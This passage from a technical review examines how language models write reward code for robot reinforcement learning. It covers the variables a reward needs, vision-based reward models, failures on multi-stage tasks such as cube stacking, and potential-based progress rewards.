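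The last row of the table counts every function that runs, so even the zero-shot cabinet function that rewards the robot while the door stays still would count. The rates for the two kinds of prompt differ by only three points, which chance could easily produce in samples of 100, yet on some tasks the resulting policies differed greatly. The table also doesn't measure how much the description helps, because all 200 prompts contained one.

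### An experiment that withholds the knowledge

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They had language models write reward code for three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, getting a ball into a goal and sweeping a puck into a hole. They varied the model, the kind of observation, and whether the model received extra knowledge. For state variables, the extra knowledge was background on how the environment works, presumably similar to the function descriptions in Language to Rewards, whose method they followed. For camera images, it was an expert demonstration. The table gives the success rates of the trained policies.

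| Observations | Model | Without extra knowledge | With extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Llama 3 (70B) | 0% | 10% |
| State variables | GPT-4o | 5% | 76% |
| Camera images | GPT-4o | 0% | 79% |

With state variables, the extra knowledge raised success by 71 points for GPT-4o but only 10 for Llama 3. Switching from Llama 3 to GPT-4o raised it by 66 points with the knowledge and 5 without. The better description and the stronger model therefore each helped little without the other. The 71- and 66-point gains are far larger than the standard errors, which are at most 7 points. However, only three tasks were tested, and a current model might need less help, particularly on a benchmark as widely documented as Meta-World.

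In Meta-World, the state is a row of numbers that contains the gripper's position and openness, the object's position and orientation, the same measurements from the previous step, and the goal. A model that doesn't know which number is which cannot even write the distance from gripper to object, which explains why GPT-4o failed without help. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a separate model call to match each entry in the row to a name, based on a written description of the system that someone still has to provide.

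### Simulator code in place of a description

A hand-built description may be unnecessary, because the simulator's source code already contains the same information. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues put the environment's code into the prompt, without any reward function, along with general tips on reward design and formatting. They did this for 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, with no task-specific recipes or templates. Eureka revises its rewards after the first draft, so its final results are weak evidence about first drafts, but they do show that a language model can work from raw code.

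This saves work for anyone who already has a simulator. According to Ma and colleagues, the only requirement is that the code exposes the environment's variables, and they consider that easy to meet. It is easy on a benchmark because the developers built each environment to train robots on that task. One of Eureka's generated rewards, for turning an object in a robot hand, takes five inputs: the object's rotation, the goal rotation, the object's spin, its position and the positions of the fingertips. The developers had already chosen and named these quantities, including the goal. People therefore still supply the knowledge, but they write it into the simulator instead of the prompt.

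A script first cuts the environment's source code down to the parts that define the state and action variables. This makes the code fit into the context window and keeps the simulator's internals out of the prompt, so the same prompt should work with other simulators. Where there is no source code, Ma and colleagues suggest supplying the state through an API, which someone would have to document.

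Prompts from 2026 still depend on supplied variables. *MLREF* (2026) tells the model to use variables from the environment as inputs and provides a sample function signature. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) limits the inputs to attributes of the environment class in the prompt. This is its first tip to the model, and it begins "Most importantly". Methods that have the model write a progress function, covered in a later section, rely on a hand-written library of features.

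### Where the variables come from on a physical robot

In a simulator, code can read the cube's exact position directly from `self.cubeA.pose.p`. On a physical robot, a perception system has to locate the cube first. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that other components have already handled perception.

For their tests on a physical Franka arm, Xie and colleagues used a depth camera and the Segment Anything Model, which divides an image into objects. The outline of each cube and the depth readings inside it gave a partial point cloud, since a camera captures only the near side. They used this to estimate the cube's position and orientation. The trained policy needed these estimates, along with the arm's joint angles and the gripper's position, but the reward code did not, because it was used only in the simulator. They report that the transfer to the physical arm required only minor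 calibration and some random noise.

Yu and colleagues had to do more, because MPC evaluates the objective while the robot moves. Their procedure had four steps:

1. F-VLM, a detector that can look for objects by name, found each object in the camera image.
2. The system collected the points of the point cloud that belonged to the object and discarded those that probably came from the background.
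3. It fitted the smallest possible rectangle around the remaining points as seen from above, then added their lowest and highest points to make a 3D box.
4. An AprilTag, a printed marker similar to a QR code, gave the position and tilt of the table.

The box then set the state of the corresponding object in the simulator, where the planner worked out the next movement.

None of the physical tasks in either test required an estimate of the most demanding entries in the descriptions, such as a faucet's joint angle or a chair's tilt. Computing the reward on the physical robot, for example to continue training there, would also require a substitute for `check_grasp`, which probably reads contact forces from the simulator. The version rewritten above uses the gripper's width, which is easy to measure, but also the cube's position, which is harder to measure. In NARRATE's physical tests, the cameras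 located objects only to within about a centimetre. That is the entire tolerance of the `near` condition, so the term would often miss a good grasp.

### Reward models that read images

If cameras have to supply the state, a reward could be computed directly from the images, with no list of variables. Klissarov and colleagues tried this on the same Meta-World tasks. They asked PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, which image in each pair better matched the task. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a policy. The policies reached 72%, about the same as with the reward code GPT-4o wrote when given extra knowledge.

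The 72% figure probably includes the gains from fine-tuning. On the puck-sweeping task, PaliGemma's preferences at first led to a success rate of only 15%, which rose substantially after the researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly 100 images captioned by GPT-4o. If 72% is an average over the three tasks and excludes the fine-tuning, the success rates on the other two would have to be nearly 100%.

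Research on such models has grown quickly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, most of which evaluate images or video. Depending on the method, the output indicates whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains, or several of these.

The survey also tests 27 of these evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so their failures are genuine. Annotators marked when the robot achieved part of the task or undid that progress, so it is possible to check whether a score falls when the robot drops something.

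The best evaluators judged finished attempts well enough to select among them or filter training data. When attempts at the same task progressed by different amounts, these evaluators' final scores identified the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

A dense reward has to be right at every step, and the evaluators did much worse at this. The table shows how well some of them detected setbacks, steps where the robot lost some of its progress, from a single camera.

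| Evaluator | Share of setbacks detected | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images at a time | 36% | 33% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% |

Even GPT-6.1 Sol missed most setbacks, and when it compared two images at a time, two thirds of its alarms were false. On attempts that included setbacks or ended unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time better than actual progress. A common measure of quality hides this problem because it checks only whether scores rise during successful attempts, so scores based on elapsed time alone get a perfect 1.0.

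Reward code does not have this weakness as long as its variables are correct. Under the few-shot function for Lift Cube, the reward drops from 3.00 to 0.24 if the cube falls back to the table while the gripper stays 20 cm above it. Code also distinguishes a bowl from a plate by name, whereas wrong placements were especially hard for the evaluators to detect. General-purpose models detected drops far more often than wrong placements, presumably because a neat placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

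These errors matter more in training than in selection, because training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward overvalues. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both task success and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

Neither approach deals well with missing information. When the camera could not see the decisive part of the scene, none of the 27 evaluators could report this, and most of those that compared two images still reported progress. Reward code has the same problem, since it will compute a number from an outdated cube position without warning. Xie and colleagues suggested combining code with neural networks, and CoRe now does so by using a vision-language model's preferences to correct a reward written as code.

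## Why tasks with several stages defeat a single objective

Reward code can have every variable it needs and still fail when the stages of a task must happen in order. To stack cube A on cube B, a robot has to reach cube A, grasp it, carry it to cube B and let go. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes long-horizon tasks as sequences of different subtasks that a successful episode has to complete. But an objective is usually one function of the current state, and the optimizer applies that same function at every step.

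A single objective for a task with several stages can fail in three ways. Terms meant for different stages may conflict when added together, which is resolved by conditions that switch terms on and off. The objective may reward an intermediate stage so highly that the robot scores better by stopping there, which is fixed by changing the rewards. And the controller may not plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of reaching the next stage, in which case a longer horizon helps.

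### Terms that conflict when added

A weighted sum can handle several stages if the terms for the early stages can stay satisfied to the end. When a robot opens a drawer, its hand stays at the handle while it pulls. When it lifts a cube, the gripper is still holding the cube at the end. Stacking is different because the robot has to hold cube A partway through the task and then release it. The sum gives "the gripper holds cube A" one fixed weight. A positive weight discourages letting go, and a negative weight discourages picking the cube up.

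Yu and colleagues had the simulated hand put an apple in a drawer, a task with several stages. The user gave four commands, and GPT-4 wrote a new objective for each.

| Command | Target for the hand | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | drawer handle | drawer open |
| Put the apple inside | apple | apple at the drawer's centre, drawer open |
| Release the apple and move away | rest position | none |
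| Close the drawer | drawer handle | drawer closed |

The terms within each command are compatible. The hand can stay near the apple while the apple moves into the open drawer. But suppose that one objective contained the terms of all four commands. With the default weight of 10 and $q$ for the drawer's opening (from 0 to 1), the drawer's share of the cost would be

$$10(q-1)^2 + 10(q-1)^2 + 10q^2$$

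This is lowest at $q = 2/3$. The hand's terms would likewise pull it to a weighted average of the handle, the apple and the rest position, probably a point in mid-air. Squared errors always produce this kind of compromise, so the planner would hold the drawer two thirds open and finish none of the four stages.

The user prevented this by splitting the task into parts, putting them in order, and watching the robot to see when each part was done (two of the later commands begin with "Good, now"). In NARRATE, a planning model and a switching rule do this work. Language to Rewards had no rewards that change over time, partly because of a choice in the prompt. Each program ends with `execute_plan`, which runs the objective for a set number of seconds, and the prompt for the hand tells GPT-4 to call it exactly once. Without that rule, GPT-4 could have written all four objectives in a row, but the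 robot would then have switched stages after fixed times, whether or not the apple was in the drawer yet.

### A reward for stopping halfway

Conditions remove the conflict over holding the cube, but they don't guarantee that the robot goes on to the last stage. Xie and colleagues print an example, a reward function for Stack Cube with the human feedback that followed.

The prompt behind the function is unlabeled, but it was almost certainly few-shot. The code has the staged form that GPT-4 picked up from examples. Its bonuses of 5 for success and 1 for a grasp match those in the expert-written Pick Cube reward, as does its 2.5 cm tolerance for the cube's position.

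At each step, the function gives a reward of 5 if the task has succeeded, meaning cube A is on cube B, at rest and out of the gripper. Otherwise, it adds up to 1 for having the gripper near cube A, 1 for grasping cube A and, only during a grasp, up to 1 for having cube A near its place on cube B.

A robot that holds cube A in place on cube B therefore gets about 3 per step. When it lets go, it loses the grasp and placement rewards and gets about 1 per step until the cube comes to rest. From then on it gets 5. Suppose the cube needs $k$ steps to come to rest, and treat the episode as if it went on forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two choices are worth

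$$\text{hold: } \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{release: } \frac{(1-\gamma^k) + 5\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

Releasing is better only if $1 + 4\gamma^k > 3$, which means $\gamma^k > 1/2$. Xie and colleagues don't specify whether they trained Stack Cube with PPO (discount factor 0.85) or SAC (0.95). At 0.85, releasing is better if it takes at most 4 steps, and at 0.95 if it takes at most 13.

Real episodes lasted 100 or 200 steps, so the infinite horizon is a good approximation except near the end. For example, with ten steps left and a discount factor of 0.85, the limit drops from 4 steps to 3. The calculation also assumes that the robot keeps receiving a reward of 5 per step after it succeeds. If the episode ended on success, the robot would get 5 only once, and two more steps of holding would be worth more.

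The risk of failure makes releasing less attractive still. Let $p$ be the probability that the cube falls off, and suppose the robot then gets about 1 per step. The condition becomes

$$(1-p)\,\gamma^k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a delay of two steps and a discount factor of 0.85, the robot should let go only if fewer than 31% of its releases fail. At a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 45%. A robot that has only just learned to carry a cube could easily fail more often than that. It could pick the cube up again, though, which makes a fall less harmful than these limits imply.

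The function also gives the robot little incentive to prepare for a good release. Hovering 2 cm above the right spot earns 2.90 per step, compared with 3 for having the cube in place, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the cube is moving.

The trained robot did what these numbers suggest. It picked up cube A, put it on cube B and kept hold of it.

The Pick Cube example probably explains the gap. In that task, the robot succeeds by holding the cube still at its goal, so the reward rises from 3 to 5 without the robot having to give up any reward along the way. GPT-4 copied this structure to a task that ends with releasing the cube. It changed the test for success but added no reward for the steps between holding the cube and releasing it.

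### What one sentence of feedback changed

In this test, the person giving feedback could see videos and a learning curve but no code. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves. They reported that the robot didn't release the cube and added one sentence of advice: "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B."

GPT-4 then revised the function. The table gives the approximate reward per step before and after, with the gripper close to cube A.

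| Situation | First draft | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cube A held in place on cube B, moving | 3 | 0 |
| Cube A held in place on cube B, at rest | 3 | 5 |
| Cube A released, still moving | 1 | 1 |
| Cube A released, at rest on cube B | 5 | 10 |

A successful release now earns a reward of 10, but the reward for holding the cube still has also risen, so the trade-off has hardly changed. Releasing is now better if $\gamma^k > 4/9$. At a discount factor of 0.85, this still allows at most 4 steps, and at 0.95 it allows 15 instead of 13.

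The more important change is probably that the reward for holding the cube still is now 5 higher than the reward for holding it while it moves. Before, the two were equal. The robot now has a strong incentive to steady the cube on cube B before doing anything else. If it then opens the gripper, the cube is likely to stay in place, which reduces both the delay and the risk of a fall. In effect, the revision added a stage between placing the cube and releasing it.

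This may be unintentional. A comment in GPT-4's code describes a reward for releasing the cube, and the code includes a bonus of 3 for an open grip. However, the bonus is in a branch that runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never collect it, and only the matching penalty of 3 takes effect.

After retraining, the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Xie and colleagues asked for a denser reward, and GPT-4 revised the function again. The new version appears to replace the penalty with a small bonus for holding the cube until it is in place and at rest. It also includes a bonus for opening the gripper, which never applies because the function returns before reaching it. Even so, the two rounds of feedback raised the success rate of few-shot rewards from zero to almost 100%. Zero-shot rewards improved less. Each of these results comes from only three generated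 functions.

The sentence of feedback added no new fact about the task. The original instruction already required the cube to be out of the gripper, and GPT-4 had included that requirement in its test for success. But GPT-4 lacked the information that a robot trained on this reward would stop one stage early.

An experienced reward designer can anticipate this. The expert-written reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, from a later version of the benchmark, has a separate part labelled "ungrasp and static reward". It first computes the gripper's width, presumably so that the robot gets some credit as soon as the fingers begin to open.

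### A planner that stops looking too soon

A planner with a fixed horizon can get stuck in the same place. Under the first-draft Stack Cube reward, a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead without discounting compares $3H$ for holding the cube with $k + 5(H-k)$ for releasing it, so it releases only if $H > 2k$. If the cube needs $k = 10$ steps to settle, the horizon must exceed 20 steps. Discounting has a similar effect, but it reduces later rewards gradually instead of ignoring those past a cutoff.

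A short horizon can also make an objective fail even when it correctly describes the finished task. In the apple example, suppose the objective has only two terms, one for the apple being at the drawer's centre and one for the drawer being closed. Both are satisfied at the end, but the drawer also starts closed. With the default weight of 5, an apple 40 cm from its target adds a penalty of $5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.8$ per step. Opening the drawer fully adds a penalty of 10 per step for as long as it stays open.

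If the drawer is open for $n$ steps, the plan incurs a penalty of at least $10n$ and can recover at most 0.8 for each step it covers. Opening the drawer is worthwhile only if the horizon is more than 12 times $n$. In the demonstration, the drawer had to stay open for several seconds while the hand moved the apple and withdrew, so the plan would have to cover more than a minute. MPC doesn't plan that far ahead, so it would leave the drawer shut.

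Splitting the task into four commands avoids both this problem and the conflict between terms, because each objective rewards something the hand can start on right away. But this explanation rests on arithmetic. Yu and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so their experiments don't show how often the horizon caused a task to fail.

### Expert rewards without their conditions

The best evidence that a plain sum can be the problem comes from a test on rewards written by experts rather than a language model. Xie and colleagues took the expert rewards for ManiSkill2 tasks, removed all the if-else statements and kept the sum of the remaining terms. The stripped rewards did about as well as GPT-4's zero-shot code on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, but they failed on three harder tasks. Xie and colleagues don't name these three, but they are almost certainly the two cabinet tasks and Push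 Chair.

When the chair is close to its target, the expert reward for Push Chair includes $2e^{-10v}$, where $v$ is the chair's speed in metres per second, to keep the chair still. When the chair is further away, the reward instead includes a term that equals $2(1 - e^{-v})$ if the chair is moving straight towards the target. If these conditions were removed and both terms always applied, the robot would get 2 per step from them while the chair was still, and about 0.6 while it moved straight towards the target at 0.3 m/s. The robot would lose reward by starting to push, although a separate term for the chair's distance from the target would make up for some of the loss over time.

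The test holds the experts' knowledge constant, so a weak language model can't explain the result. But it doesn't show that no plain sum could work, because experts writing without conditions would have chosen different terms and weights. GPT-4's zero-shot code for Open Cabinet Door is close to a plain sum, and policies reportedly learned faster with it than with the full expert reward. Xie and colleagues' conclusion that staged rewards are necessary goes too far, even allowing for the doubts about that printed function.

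GPT-4's own code for Push Chair supports the same conclusion as the stripped rewards. Policies trained on its zero-shot code failed, while those trained on its few-shot code solved the task reliably. The comments in the zero-shot function list stages for moving to the chair, pushing it, and keeping it upright, but none for bringing it to rest. The few-shot function gives extra reward once the gripper is within 20 cm of the chair, and more once the chair is within 30 cm of its target, where it also starts to reward low speed.

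However, the few-shot function had other advantages besides its stages. It gives the chair's tilt a weight of 0.2, multiplies the action penalty by 0.000001 and uses the same $2e^{-10v}$ as the expert reward for this task, which was not among the available examples. GPT-4 probably copied these details from an expert reward for a similar task or had memorized them from the benchmark's public code. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a closely matching expert template is useful than that GPT-4 can work out the stages of an unfamiliar task.

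### One program for the whole trajectory

A single piece of code can cover several stages if the optimizer plans the whole task at once and each stage has its own variables. In *M3P-R1*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such code from a task description. The code is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns are whole numbers (such as which gap between obstacles to fly through) and others are continuous (such as the exact position at each step). A solver then looks for a trajectory that satisfies all the constraints.

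The benchmark has five kinds of "single-modal" task: planning footsteps, choosing where fingertips should touch an object, reaching with an arm, grasping, and flying a drone. "Multi-modal" tasks combine several of these modes of operation (the term doesn't refer to images or text). Four of the eight combinations have steps in a set order, such as a drone flying closer to a target and then reaching for it with an arm. In the other four, several robots have to meet or several arms have to reach the same target. The multi-modal score therefore only partly measures performance on multi-stage tasks.

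The flying arm shows how such a program avoids the problems above. Flying and reaching have separate variables and constraints, so they don't have to share a target. The drone's final position appears in both parts, so the solver must choose one from which the arm can reach its target. And because the solver optimizes the complete trajectory at once, it can't return a good first stage that makes the next one impossible.

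Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on 100 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,040 problems, with rewards for code that followed the format, called the right functions, ran, and produced a correct trajectory. The trained model writes the program for a new task in a single pass. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

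| Author of the program | Single-modal | Multi-modal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 58.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 65.3 | 40.3 |
| M3P-R1 | 91.7 | 80.9 |

M3P-R1 beat GPT-5.2, the best of the prompt-only models, by 26.4 points on single-modal tasks and 40.6 points on multi-modal ones. Its plans succeeded in 35 of 40 trials on physical arms and drones.

GPT-5.2's drop from 65% to 40% could mostly reflect having more parts to get right. If a task has two independent parts and each succeeds 65.3% of the time, both succeed 43% of the time. A control experiment by Sun and colleagues gives better evidence that combining stages is itself difficult. They supplied expert-written programs for the individual modes, which solved every single-modal task. GPT-5.2 only had to select the right programs and predict the values that link them, such as a meeting point or the place where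 the arm takes over. It still succeeded on only 63.2% of multi-modal tasks, because a badly chosen link can make the next part impossible. In M3P-R1's programs, the solver determines those values together with everything else.

Some of GPT-5.2's failures had little to do with stages. Only 60% of its multi-modal programs ran, compared with 88% of its single-modal ones, and about two thirds of those that ran were correct. Repairing crashing code, as Text2Reward does, would probably have narrowed the gap. M3P-R1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree, and 42% of its failures were programs that did not run. Another 30% used too coarse an approximation, such as too few obstacle-free regions, and 18% called the wrong functions. Only 10% produced a valid solution to the wrong task, for example by flying around the wrong side of an obstacle.

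The method also depends on 23 ready-made functions for the individual modes, and its solver needs a map of a static environment. Sun and colleagues leave contact-rich tasks to future work, so the result doesn't directly apply to pushing a chair.

### The learner, the model or the single pass

One could object that the problem lies with the learner rather than the reward. Under the first Stack Cube function, at either discount factor, a clean release within four steps was worth more than holding on, so a learner that had tried enough clean releases should have discovered this.

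Two recent papers support this view. *LEACL* (2026) trains robots on long manipulation tasks using only a sparse reward for completion. A language model splits the task into subtasks and writes specifications for them, which a standard algorithm uses to build a curriculum of practice problems. *RMTL* (2026) also treats exploration as a central difficulty, because an untrained policy rarely reaches the end of a long task. It varies the gripper's starting position according to a reverse curriculum, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for pick-and-place.

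Better exploration would help, but LEACL still has a language model identify the stages, and RMTL still divides the task into small subtasks and chooses which one is active. Both supply the order of the task partly through the training procedure, so less of it has to be written into the reward. With a standard learner, the reward has to include the stages. In the Stack Cube experiment, the feedback changed only the reward, and the robot went from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

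In tests so far, newer models have still had difficulty with tasks that have several stages. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* reports that Text2Reward did badly on two long tasks even with GPT-4o. It attributes this to treating a task as a whole, although the expert-written reward did no better on those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of Sun and colleagues' combined tasks, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. But neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5.2 is still a leading model, and a stronger one might well include the release stage without being told.

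The M3P-R1 result supports this objection. Qwen3-8B improved from 25% to 81% on multi-modal tasks while still writing each program in one pass. When Sun and colleagues left the two three-part combinations out of the reinforcement learning in another run, the model scored 12 points lower on them than it did with them included, but still beat GPT-5.2 by 23 points. A model can therefore succeed on combined tasks in a single pass, provided it has learned from enough solved problems of a similar kind.

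The case against writing a reward in a single pass is therefore narrower. GPT-4 could identify releasing the cube as a required step, and it could write a working reward once it was told where training had stalled. A better model may predict such stalls from the code, as a human expert often can. To test this, researchers would need to have a current model write several Stack Cube rewards without training feedback, some as plain sums and some in stages, and train the same learner on each.

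## Objectives that track the stage of the task

A staged objective needs a plan, a rule for telling which stage the robot has reached, and a way to score progress within each stage. PRM4RL, the method in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, gets all three from a single GPT-4o response before any training. The response is a Python program with the model's reasoning written as comments.

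### From a list of stages to a reward

GPT-4o first lists the task's stages in a "verb + noun" format. For a task where the robot must pick up an object and bring it to a goal, the published list is "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object".

It then writes a function $\Psi(s)$, a chain of if-else conditions that takes the state $s$ and returns the number of the current stage, counting from 0. A progress function, $\Phi(s)$, adds that number to the progress within the stage, which should run from 0 to 1. A robot halfway through the third stage should therefore have $\Phi = 2.5$.

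The reward is the change in progress, with a discount, plus a bonus for success:

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + r_{\text{bonus}}\,\mathbb{I}(s_{t+1})$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the new state meets the success conditions and 0 otherwise. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's name as an extra input. Because $\Psi$ is ordinary code, the system can look up the stage at every step without calling the language model again.

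Much of GPT-4o's plan came from the prompt. The first three stages of the published plan match the prompt's sample stages word for word: "move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal". The prompt also describes how to tell that a move or a grasp is complete, suggests measuring progress as a distance divided by its initial value, and gives the rule for adding up the stages. GPT-4o's own addition was releasing the object, which the success test doesn't require because it checks only whether the object is within 7 cm of the goal.

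### Why standing still stops paying

Using $\Phi$ itself as the reward may give the robot little reason to finish, because a robot that stops at $\Phi = 0.8$ still receives 0.8 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.85, stopping there forever gives a discounted return of $0.8/0.15 \approx 5.3$. The first Stack Cube reward had the same problem.

Under PRM4RL's reward, the same robot gets

$$0.85 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.12$$

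per step. Over an endless episode this adds up to $-0.12/0.15 = -0.8$, so by standing still the robot slowly gives back the credit for the progress it had made. If it slips back to 0.6, it loses 0.29 in one step. If it advances to 1.0, it gains 0.05.

### The invariance theorem

Researchers call this method potential-based reward shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, where $s'$ is the state after $s$. It also proves that a shaping term of any other form can change the optimal policy in some environments.

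To see why the theorem holds, add up the shaping terms over an episode of three steps, writing $\Phi_t$ for $\Phi(s_t)$:

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

The intermediate potential terms cancel. In an endless episode with a bounded potential, the $\gamma^T\Phi_T$ term goes to zero, so the shaping contributes $-\Phi_0$. The robot cannot influence this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. Two policies that start from the same state therefore differ in return only through the original reward, which here is the success bonus.

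The PRM4RL paper proves the same result using the optimal action values $Q^*(s,a)$, the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes these values to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, the best action doesn't change.

In episodic tasks, the potential has to be zero in the final state, otherwise the robot keeps some credit for ending at high progress. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes cut off by a time limit. PRM4RL's formula does not set the final potential to zero. This omission hardly matters for most of an episode, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, the leftover credit discounted to the start is less than 1% of the final potential. It matters more in the last few steps.

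### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem is about which policies are best, so a learner may still take a very long time to find one. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial action values are higher by $\Phi$. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and whether it helps or hinders learning depends on how good the guess is. The PRM4RL paper presents this equivalence as a theorem on "convergence efficiency", but the equivalence doesn't prove anything about speed.

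Even a potential equal to the true optimal values can fail to guide a learner. Müller and Kudenko gave one to a learner crossing a 25-by-25 grid. The learner found the way quickly when its initial action values were all 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

Small steps forward can also earn a negative reward. Under Müller and Kudenko's formula, the shaping term is positive only if the potential increases by more than $(1-\gamma)\Phi/\gamma$. At $\Phi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.85$ that threshold is about 0.14, so moving from 0.8 to 0.9 gives the robot a shaping reward of $-0.035$. Standing still would give it $-0.12$, which is worse, but a learner that has never tried standing still has no experience from which to make that comparison.

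PRM4RL's potentials grow with every stage, so a robot in a later stage must make more progress per step to keep the shaping reward from going negative. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 with SAC and 0.8 with PPO. At $\Phi = 2.5$, the robot must raise its potential in one step by about 0.025 with SAC and by 0.625, more than half a stage, with PPO.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the success test is correct. If the test accepts a cube that the gripper is still holding, the optimal policy for the shaped reward may well keep holding it. The theorem does not guarantee that the plan makes sense either, or that the code correctly measures progress through it.

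### A flawed progress function

The pick-and-place function printed in the paper shows how much a progress function's value can differ from actual progress. The table gives the function's value in several situations for a goal 20 cm from where the object starts, assuming that the last stage begins 7 cm from the goal, where the success test is met.

| Situation | Stage | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 40 cm from the object | move to object | 0 |
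| Gripper 20 cm above the object | grasp object | 1.49 |
| Gripper at the object | grasp object | 1.09 |
| Object lifted by 1 cm | move to goal | about −17 |
| Object halfway to the goal | move to goal | 2 |
| Object at the goal | release object | 1 |

In the first stage, GPT-4o's code divides the gripper's current distance from the object by what it labels the initial distance. But it computes both from the gripper's current position, so the ratio is 1 and progress is 0 until the object moves. The second stage measures the height of the gripper instead of the object, so the potential falls as the gripper comes down to grasp. The third stage divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already travelled, and the distance travelled is tiny just after the lift. The last stage sets total progress to 1 when it should be close to 4.

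The theorem applies to this function too. A robot that lifts the object loses about 18 in reward in one step (with a discount factor of 0.99) but regains it while carrying the object to the goal, so the best policy is still to deliver it. But an untrained policy would quickly learn not to lift anything. This exact function seems unlikely to have produced good training results, and it may not be the one behind the published curves.

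The plan itself reads perfectly well. GPT-4o made its mistakes in the arithmetic, even where the prompt had described the right calculation.

### What PRM4RL achieved

PRM4RL, presented at NeurIPS 2025, was tested on ten Meta-World tasks and five ManiSkill tasks, with five random seeds per task. It did better than the other methods on nearly all of them. The largest gaps were on the hole and peg tasks, where it reached nearly 100% and every baseline stayed below 15%.

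The Text2Reward baseline used published reward functions on seven of the 15 tasks and newly generated ones on the other eight. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the published functions, so on those seven tasks PRM4RL also had the advantage of a newer model. It did not have this advantage on the peg-and-hole task, which is one of the other eight.

Another baseline, adapted from a planning method called ELLM, helps explain why PRM4RL works. It received the same stage names and the same $\Psi$, but rewarded the policy only for completing a stage. It too stayed under 15% on the peg and the hole. On these tasks, the policy therefore needed graded feedback within each stage as well as information about the stages.

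An ablation on Meta-World supports this. Policies did about as well with the stage names and the expert-written reward as with the expert reward alone. With PRM4RL's reward but no stage names, they learned more slowly but still outperformed Text2Reward's policies.

In another version, the policy received $\Phi$ directly as its reward. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. The researchers explain that some failed attempts earned high rewards, so training pushed the policy towards them. This would be expected if a robot can collect a large $\Phi$ at every step by stopping short of the goal. The pick-and-place function, as printed, would make the problem worse, since it gives 2 per step for an object halfway to the goal and 1 for an object that has arrived.

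### Progress as a guide to exploration

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to write a progress function, but relies on it much less. Its method, ProgressCounts, uses progress only to decide which states count as new.

GPT-4 Turbo receives a one-sentence task description, the environment's variables, and three library functions that compute the distance between two objects, the distance from an object to its goal, and the angle between two orientations. The model writes a function that returns one progress value for each stage (the prompt mentions one or two stages) and indicates whether that value should go up or down.

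Fixed rules then divide the range of each value into bins, with finer bins for later stages. During training, the system counts how often the robot has visited each bin $b$ and adds a bonus to the sparse success reward:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c(b)}}$$

Here $c(b)$ is the count and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The first visit to a bin earns 0.001 and the ten-thousandth earns 0.00001. A robot that stops halfway therefore soon earns almost nothing for stopping there, and it matters little whether the model weighted the stages sensibly.

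On 20 tasks with two simulated robot hands, ProgressCounts reached an average success rate of 0.59. Sarukkai and colleagues report that this is 13% higher than with expert-written dense rewards and 4% higher than with Eureka. For each task, they generated four progress functions, each in a single pass, and trained a policy with each. The 0.59 average includes only the best of the four for each task. Eureka used 80 candidates.

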